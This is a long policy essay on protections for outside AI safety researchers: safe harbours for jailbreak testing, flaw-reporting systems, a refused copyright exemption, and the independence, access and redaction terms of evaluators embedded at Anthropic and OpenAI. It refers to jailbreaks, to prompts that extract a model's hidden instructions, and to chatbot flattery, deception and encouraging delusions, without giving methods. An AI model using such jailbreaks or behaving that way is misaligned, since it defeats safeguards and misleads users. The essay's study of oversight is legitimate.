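A terrorist who asks a chatbot about nerve agents can also claim to be doing research. Harrington and Vermeulen acknowledge that attackers and safety researchers look the same to the company. Longpre and colleagues answer that their safe harbours depend on conduct, so an attacker who never reports a flaw, or who uses it to hurt someone, gets no protection. This works well for lawsuits, where a court can look back at what the person did, but it doesn't help with bans, because the company has to decide while the person is still asking questions.

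Registration helps more. Suppose that a company's monitors flag 10,000 accounts in a month and 100 of them belong to good-faith researchers. If the company knows nothing else, a flagged account has a 1% chance of belonging to a researcher, and banning it is sensible. Now suppose that 80 of the researchers have registered and that 20 attackers have managed to register too. The chance that a flagged, registered account belongs to a researcher is

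80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

The company can read those 100 files carefully and still ban the other 9,900 accounts immediately. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how well the institutions check people. If 320 attackers passed those checks, the 80% would fall to 20%.

The check on institutions also excludes some people the proposal is meant to help. Southen, an artist, would have needed a recognised organisation to vouch for him under the criteria the paper sketches.

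Companies also need to ban people quickly, since someone who has just received half of a recipe for a weapon may get the rest within the hour. The appeals design allows for this by giving unregistered accounts no special treatment and letting the company suspend even a registered account before hearing an appeal. A researcher suspended by mistake therefore loses access until her appeal is heard. A company could limit this harm by blocking only the dangerous subject while it investigates, so that she could continue her other work.

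The last worry is that publishing flaws will help attackers. Klyman and colleagues reply that "Safety testing does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This is too strong. Some adversaries will, but a published jailbreak also helps people who could never have found one themselves. The 2024 paper is more careful. It relies on the confidentiality period and stricter disclosure rules for the most dangerous flaws, and says the trade-offs need more empirical study.

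Waiting 90 days to publish a jailbreak doesn't remove the danger, since variations on it can still work after the original is fixed. But a researcher can publish the failure rate without the method, as a company can when it reports on its bounty. The Copyright Office reviewed several jailbreak studies and found that the researchers had shortened harmful answers, shown only a few examples or left the answers out.

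### One report for every affected company

Researchers who are safe from bans and lawsuits may still have nowhere useful to send their findings. In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers, some of whom had found a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, addressed this problem in a second paper, "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. He told Stanford HAI that people either emailed the developer quietly about a flaw and heard nothing more, or announced it on social media to shame the company.

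The paper makes three proposals. Researchers would file standard reports with basic facts such as the version of the system and how to reproduce the flaw. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. A shared Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw.

The broader disclosure programmes would accept reports of biased salary advice, which most public bounties redirect or refuse. The company wouldn't necessarily have to pay for such a report, but it would have to treat the problem as a flaw and deal with it.

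The shared centre addresses a gap left by a safe harbour. Researchers have tested a single jailbreaking technique on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, and the Zulu prompts might also work on several chatbots. If the researcher tells one company, only that company can repair its model. When she publishes after 90 days, the others learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

But every additional recipient could leak the report. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with 20. A centre should therefore send a working jailbreak only to developers that probably have the flaw, and give everyone else a general warning.

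Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced FLARE-AI, an open-source system built on this idea, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (July 2026). A user fills in one form, and the system produces a machine-readable report. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the user can then send it to model developers, government agencies, incident databases or an independent body that coordinates repairs. Cybersecurity has had a similar system for years.

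The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI*, surveys 12 ways to report AI flaws and describes five recurring problems in their design. One is poor guidance for cases of strict liability, where someone can break the law whatever their intentions. For example, a person who gets an image generator to produce child abuse material may not be able to legally attach the evidence to a report.

FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

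### The request for a copyright exemption

Some researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI, and a group of academics and security organisations asked to extend the proposed exemption to other harmful outputs.

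The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of this research. Industry groups objected that the exemption was far too broad and could cover Blu-ray players with AI features. They also argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Office could not change.

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the request. She called the research valuable and thought it probably didn't infringe copyright. But she found that Section 1201 was unlikely to apply to it, after considering three supposed locks:

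- **Accounts:** A banned researcher who opens a new account with a valid password may break the company's terms, but she hasn't broken the lock.
- **Rate limits:** These cap how fast a user can send prompts. A program that waits before trying again is obeying the limit.
- **Safeguards:** A jailbreak is still a prompt, and the system processes it like any other.

The Register concluded that the companies' control of their platforms was holding back the research. She cited Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal safe harbours don't prevent account suspensions. She also found no specific example of research that Section 1201 had stopped, and pointed out that Southen had completed his project despite the bans. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

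Researchers did not get the exemption, but in explaining the decision, the government's copyright experts wrote that ordinary jailbreaking probably doesn't break this law, which should make a company less confident about suing under it. The Register also worried that an exemption could backfire by implying that everything outside it was illegal. A court could still disagree with the experts' reading, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, already had. It thought a researcher who used a jailbreak to reveal a model's hidden instructions would be breaking a digital lock.

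The Register also argued that heavy uninvited testing that ignores a company's limits could make it harder for the company to offer cheap or free services, because the tests run on the company's servers and large models cost money to run. The 2024 paper gives this point little attention. A safe harbour could reasonably let a company cap the volume of tests, as long as it applied the same cap to friendly and critical researchers.

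### Voluntary promises and state laws

Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some companies supported a safe harbour, but that several had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. A company's lawyers have reason to be cautious, because a safe harbour limits what the company can do in unforeseen cases and gives it no legal benefit in return.

In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne published standard wording, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, for its customers to adopt (HackerOne (2026)). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party sues them. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the Justice Department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's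 *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

This is close to the legal safe harbour of the 2024 paper. The platform's rules for ordinary security research also refer disputes about good faith to common best practices, which is fairer to researchers than leaving them to a company's sole discretion. But the announcement named no company that had adopted the AI version, and it didn't include a promise to leave researchers' accounts open, so the Zulu researcher could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose her account on the fourth day.

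State laws haven't filled the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

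That review concerns people who use a model to test other systems, such as a security tester who asks a chatbot to help examine a client's network. It doesn't directly settle what the bills mean for someone who tests the chatbot itself, but both kinds of researcher send prompts that look like an attacker's and depend on how the company responds. Disclose.io infers that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives a company one more reason to refuse a doubtful request. The same duty could make the company quicker to ban a doubtful account.

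The bills define catastrophes as mass casualties or, in many cases, more than $1 billion of damage, so no ordinary test comes near their thresholds. But companies have to act on what a model could help someone do, long before any such damage occurs. They were also refusing requests for help with hacking before legislators drafted any of these bills, so the laws reinforce an existing practice.

Disclose.io thinks Connecticut's law has the best wording because it counts an act as a cyberattack only if the person lacked authorisation or exceeded it. The definition therefore excludes a tester who has her client's permission. The company may still treat her request as misuse, and only a safe harbour would forbid that. The Zulu researcher would need a safe harbour, since she has no permission from the company whose chatbot she is testing.

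## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even with a safe harbour, researchers who test a chatbot through an ordinary account can't examine unreleased models or check how the company uses them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outsiders as embedded evaluators to do both. These evaluators see far more than customers do, but the companies choose them and can remove information from their reports.

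### METR's spring pilot

Some of the terms in earlier assessor contracts were relaxed for METR's pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model before its launch. METR wants to repeat the study periodically, so its deadlines needn't depend on product launches.

The companies could redact their own non-public information but couldn't veto the public report, and any of them could leave silently before approving its evidence. METR first wrote a private report for each company, so a company could learn what METR thought of it and then drop out.

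METR admitted that it had held back some weak but unflattering claims. It recommended clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### The autumn agreements

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He also asked each leading company to give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported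 the idea.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will red-team new models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic funds the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decides which passages fall into those categories. Anthropic gives its other evaluators,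 including Accenture and SecureBio, less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors. They were METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

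| | METR's pilot | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | Six staff with employee-like access | Embedded staff, with less access than METR | Embedded staff, within an agreed scope |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | None, but free tokens | Anthropic pays | METR takes none; OpenAI generally offers to pay assessors |
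| Grounds for redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Unclear | Confidential information |
| Delay | None; companies saw a draft one week before the planned date | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI may request one |
| Right to say that something was removed | Yes, though METR noted only the most relevant redactions | Yes, in the November report | Unclear | Unclear |
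| Who can end it | Each company, silently, until it approved its evidence | Anthropic, since no law requires the access | Unclear | OpenAI, since no law requires the access; Apollo's pilot lasts four months |

Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a report delayed by two months could appear after a newer model has replaced the one it covers. An assessor can refuse a non-binding request, but has a reason to agree if it hopes to be invited back.

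The different terms also make it harder to compare the companies. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that inconsistent methods have the same effect, according to EconoTimes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first major test of embedded evaluation at Anthropic began a month before Amodei's essay. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

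METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. If a better model helps its makers build the next one sooner, the acceleration can compound, which leaves less time to test each model and repair its safeguards.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before:

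acceleration = recent growth per year / earlier growth per year

An acceleration of 2 means that one year now brings as much improvement as two years did before. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Trend in Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
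| Trend with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The last figure has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which makes Anthropic's models look weaker by comparison than they are.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, and Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, then without AI it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. If it is now progressing at 1.3 times the old rate, the figure without AI would be 1.06, and if it is progressing at 3 times the old rate, the figure would be 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

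These estimates apply to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers, however, saw signs that this might soon change. Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team.

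#### What the access revealed

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic had said that AI sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just below 2, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators pointed to 1.97.

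Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed the number was so close to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

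An outsider with only the public report could not have made this correction. The correction is also better evidence of METR's independence than the main finding. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like that its models are improving twice as fast but are less likely to like that its risk report played this down.

### What Anthropic removed

For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That is broader than the preset categories it described in October, perhaps because the assessment had begun two months earlier. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

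METR exercised that right at the top of the report. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

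Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because a competitor could use a list of bottlenecks to decide where to put its researchers, and an estimate of algorithmic progress to judge how much it could improve without more chips. If rapid progress is dangerous, helping every developer match it could increase the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular cut.

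The missing evidence matters more because, as METR wrote, much of it had several plausible interpretations. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has at least doubled, and METR thinks the hidden evidence is four times as likely if it has as if it hasn't. If METR is right, the reader's odds should rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

But the reader also thinks there is a 40% chance that METR has misjudged the evidence, and that it actually favours neither answer. The reader's belief is then

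0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%

If Anthropic released the evidence, the reader could examine it and move towards 80% or back towards 50%. The example assumes that METR is honest and that the reader doubts only its judgement.

A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for publishing evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepted that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but she wanted them to be able to read the evidence and reach their own view. She argued that publishing it would let companies copy each other's safety methods, let outside scientists join the debate about standards, and make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

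Cotra thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, leaving a careful reader with an interpretation "about as good as mine". The Anthropic report fell well short, partly because evidence about why research is going faster can also show a competitor how to speed up its own.

#### The check that Anthropic dropped

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this. The check would have helped outsiders judge whether safety work was keeping up with the faster progress.

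Redaction rules don't cover evidence that an evaluator never received. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although overall it gave METR more access than METR expected. Readers know about the cancelled check because METR disclosed it. An evaluator therefore needs to be able to report refused requests as well as redactions.

### The letter to Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report, asking among other things about the basis for the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. The reasons were again commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers.

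"We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic's agreement has some value because it has seen all the evidence, but it can't replace an outside check because Anthropic is the company being assessed.

The refusal is broader than the stated reason requires, because parliamentary committees can take evidence in private without giving it to a competitor. Anthropic still has some grounds for caution, since a committee can later decide to publish the evidence, and a company can't enforce an NDA against what a member says in Parliament.

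A compromise would be to let AISI read the full report. AISI already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of Anthropic's models. It could tell the committee whether the redactions matched the stated reason and whether the redacted evidence supported METR's estimate. In his letter, White praised Anthropic's work with AISI but did not offer such a check.

### The comparison with bank examiners

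Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Their daily work is similar in that both can question staff and follow a problem over several months, instead of relying on documents the institution sends them.

Bank examiners and METR have very different powers. A US bank must let federal examiners see its records, and the agency that employs them can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to stop an unsafe practice. Anthropic invited METR, could decline its requests and doesn't have to act on its findings. SE Gyges is right to object to the comparison, but exaggerates in writing that bank regulators "will send bank employees to prison", because that takes a prosecutor and a court.

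Bank examiners also receive public salaries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees those banks must pay even if they dislike an examiner's conclusions.

US bank examiners also face stricter rules on changing jobs than AI evaluators do. A senior examiner generally has to wait a year after leaving before working for a bank they supervised. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

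Unlike US bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its findings, subject to redactions. Examiners can work in secret because their agency can force a bank to change. METR has no such power and influences Anthropic mainly through what it tells other people, so redactions weaken METR more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

### Social ties, staff numbers and revocable access

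In September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company, mainly because it was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

#### Social ties

METR has written that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants are generally considered to have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated people at the firm they audit, and thinks the same standard would probably disqualify METR.

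METR has mainly responded by disclosing such ties. Readers then know to be careful, but not how much to discount a finding. Review by a colleague, as in the case of the job offer, helps if the colleague is more detached, but helps less if both people have the same friends.

A rule excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave too few capable evaluators, since many people learn this work at the companies or alongside their staff. Narrower rules would be easier to follow. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. It also criticises an evaluators' checklist for covering only staff who work for the company at the same time. METR could correctly answer "No" for the colleague with the job offer.

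Bak-Coleman gives another case from the spring pilot. Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI for METR, was among those credited on the report, which covered OpenAI, but its checklist didn't mention his recent job there. Readers would want to know about that job, even though it doesn't show that he favoured OpenAI and a former employee may know where to look for problems.

An assessor's ties to a competitor can matter too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of OpenAI's main competitors partly owns OpenAI's assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements include no information on whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines handle a similar problem by letting experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote. Goodfire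 could similarly contribute technical work and leave the final judgement about OpenAI to another assessor.

METR's published findings are some evidence against the claim that its ties make it a harmless critic. It corrected Anthropic on the pace of the company's research, and in October it wrote that another part of the same risk report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". But nobody can know what METR would have written if its staff had no friends at Anthropic.

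#### Staff numbers

METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges concludes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work.

An evaluator doesn't have to watch everyone, however. Suppose that Anthropic makes 2,000 safety decisions in a year and 5% of them break its rules. An evaluator who examines 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation:

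1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> = 95%

If only one of the 2,000 decisions is seriously wrong, the chance of finding it among the 60 falls to 3%. A small team can therefore find a common error but will probably miss a single serious one. The sample must also be random, which is hard to guarantee if the company can decline requests.

METR can hire more people. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August 2026. Hiring weakens the objection over time, although new staff need training and METR is now also working at OpenAI.

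#### Revocable access

Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can make METR leave. METR acknowledged in the November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Embedding may add to this pressure, because an evaluator with a desk and internal tools has more access to lose than one who tests a single model for two weeks.

However, Anthropic has publicly named METR and promised ongoing access, so it can't end the arrangement as quietly as a company could have left the spring pilot. If METR's staff left soon after an unfavourable report, journalists and regulators would ask why. This gives METR some protection, mainly against Anthropic ending the arrangement outright. Anthropic could still respond to criticism by declining more requests or narrowing the next assessment.

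A contract could reduce this risk by setting a minimum length for the arrangement and requiring notice before it ends. It could also guarantee the evaluator the right to publish a final statement listing any unfinished work. The company could still end the arrangement, but it would have to do so openly.

Gyges goes further and suggests that choosing METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The November reports make this less convincing, because Anthropic let METR publish a correction to Anthropic's own risk report. But governments might still treat a voluntary arrangement as a substitute for legal oversight, which a company can't simply decline.

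### Who should pay

METR relies on donations, but Gyges argues that it isn't financially independent because it accepts free tokens from AI companies that may be worth millions of dollars. During the November assessment, METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. Publishing the value of those tokens would let readers judge how large the subsidy was.

Gyges also traces some of METR's donations. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, once funded the organisation that METR split off from. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR but admits having no proof.

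These links are a fair reason for disclosure. But they don't let Anthropic cut off METR's income, and a donor who owns Anthropic shares may still want to know about the company's risks.

Accenture's ties to Anthropic are much more direct. Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a business group built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture both uses and recommends to clients.

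Anthropic says evaluators need independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but the managers who run its Claude business may depend on the relationship for their success. It would help if Accenture kept its evaluators separate from that business and didn't tie their pay to its sales.

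Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it announced the Accenture deal, saying that pooled or government funding would be better and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. According to EconoTimes, it aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to help, covering who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent.

Pooled funding reduces a company's leverage over evaluators most when the company can't leave the pool. Suppose an evaluation team costs $20 million a year. If Anthropic pays the full amount, it can threaten to withdraw all of it. If five companies contribute equally to a voluntary pool, Anthropic can withdraw $4 million, or 20%. If all five must contribute, it can't withdraw anything.

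A pool also needs someone other than its contributors to choose the evaluators, because even competing companies might all prefer that nobody examine a practice they share, such as short testing before launch.

Government funding would free evaluators from relying on the companies' money but expose them to politics. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to Chan and Huamani, and a government that loses interest could cut the funding. Better funding also wouldn't determine what evaluators may see or publish. METR took no fee for its assessment of Anthropic, but most of its best evidence is still secret.

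## Standards and laws that set the terms of access

A company that invites outside evaluators also sets their terms of access, and it can offer worse terms next time. Evaluators have responded by publishing a common standard. Legislators in Europe and the United States have also begun to write rules, though the American rules in force so far mostly require companies to describe any outside testing, without requiring them to have it done.

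### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI systems, published its first standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve member organisations and argues that many have close ties to the AI industry through donors and former staff.

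AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, and evaluators fill in a checklist for each report. Its main rules on independence, funding and disclosure are these:

- The company under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- With each evaluation, it must disclose relevant conflicts, such as equity stakes or staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.
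- It must publish a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities it finds.

The AI Evaluator Forum set out fuller demands on access and publication in an open letter of 18 September 2026. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum asks companies to give embedded evaluators the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. The Forum says evaluators should have full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board. They should publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, in which the company may remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. Their funding should continue even if their findings reflect badly on the company.

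Current arrangements fall short of this. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information for any reason. The letter also rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company, which would seem to exclude Accenture, whose appointment Anthropic announced on the day the letter appeared.

The letter names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are evaluators, which limits what their adoption can achieve, because evaluators can disclose their own conflicts of interest on their own but need developers to give them access to models.

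AEF-1 also leaves evaluators a lot of freedom over how they are funded. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets the group take donations from AI companies' employees if it publishes the share of revenue they provide. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% and OpenAI employees 6%. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading companies. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by early November 2026, and its donors get no editorial control, but a group that relies on employees of two companies for 38% of its income has some reason to avoid upsetting them.

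Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in AEF-1 besides its lack of rules on recent jobs. For instance, the standard requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and doesn't draw on the large literature on conflicts of interest. This seems fair, since medical journals have dealt with the same problems for decades.

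### How Transluce decides who hears first

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, shows how an evaluator can meet AEF-1's rule on vulnerabilities. It divides flaws into two kinds and treats each differently.

A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that could soon help a malicious person do real harm, and that the developer can fix with a specific technical change. Transluce generally reports a vulnerability to the developer first and publishes it within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is making a genuine effort to fix it. Transluce may also warn other companies whose systems may have the same flaw.

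Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into the other category, behavioural flaws, which include flattery, deception, hate speech and harmful answers to people in a mental health crisis. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or harm it.

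Secrecy has different effects in the two cases. If an agent leaks its users' emails, an early announcement helps thieves. But suppose a chatbot harms 100 new users a day by encouraging their delusions, and a public warning would lead 20 of them to avoid it. Over 60 days without a warning, the chatbot would harm 1,200 people who would otherwise have avoided it, and a warning would have helped few attackers.

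Companies make a similar distinction in their bug bounties. They pay for reports of the email leak but send complaints about harmful advice to a feedback form, where they get less attention. Transluce's policy instead gives people who find harmful advice more freedom to publish.

Transluce's policy lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a vulnerability requires a specific fix, which developers often can't provide. The policy probably means that Transluce tells the developer first because of the danger, even when a full repair is unlikely.

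Transluce also allows itself exceptions. It may withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, or keep some attack prompts secret to check later whether a repair worked. It may skip advance notice to a company that offers researchers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against them, which gives companies a small incentive to behave better. The most important exception is that binding agreements, such as an NDA signed to get privileged access, may override the policy, including the 60-day limit. Transluce then promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the contract permits. It became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November, so this exception could already apply to its most important findings.

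### Europe, California and New York

A law can bind the company as well as the evaluator. The table compares the EU's Code of Practice with two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In effect; signing is voluntary | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
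| Must outsiders test? | Yes, with two exceptions | No | No |
| Who chooses them? | The company, from qualified and independent evaluators | The company, if it uses any | The company, if it uses any |
| Guaranteed access | "Adequate" access, information and time; some free access after release | None | None |
| Can the company block publication? | Generally for no more than 30 business days, for testing after release | Yes, by contract | Yes, by contract |
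| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

#### The EU Code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't explicitly call for outside audits of those evaluations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes the Act's requirements in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

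Under the Code, qualified outsiders must evaluate a model before release unless one of two exceptions applies. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model whose risks the company has already assessed. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and pose no new risks. A smaller version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship usually shouldn't, because companies build flagships to score higher.

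The other exception applies when a company looks early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This is sensible if nobody is available to do the work, but the company writes the contract, and an evaluator may turn down the job because of a low fee or a broad NDA. The exception would be harder to abuse if companies had to publish the terms they offered.

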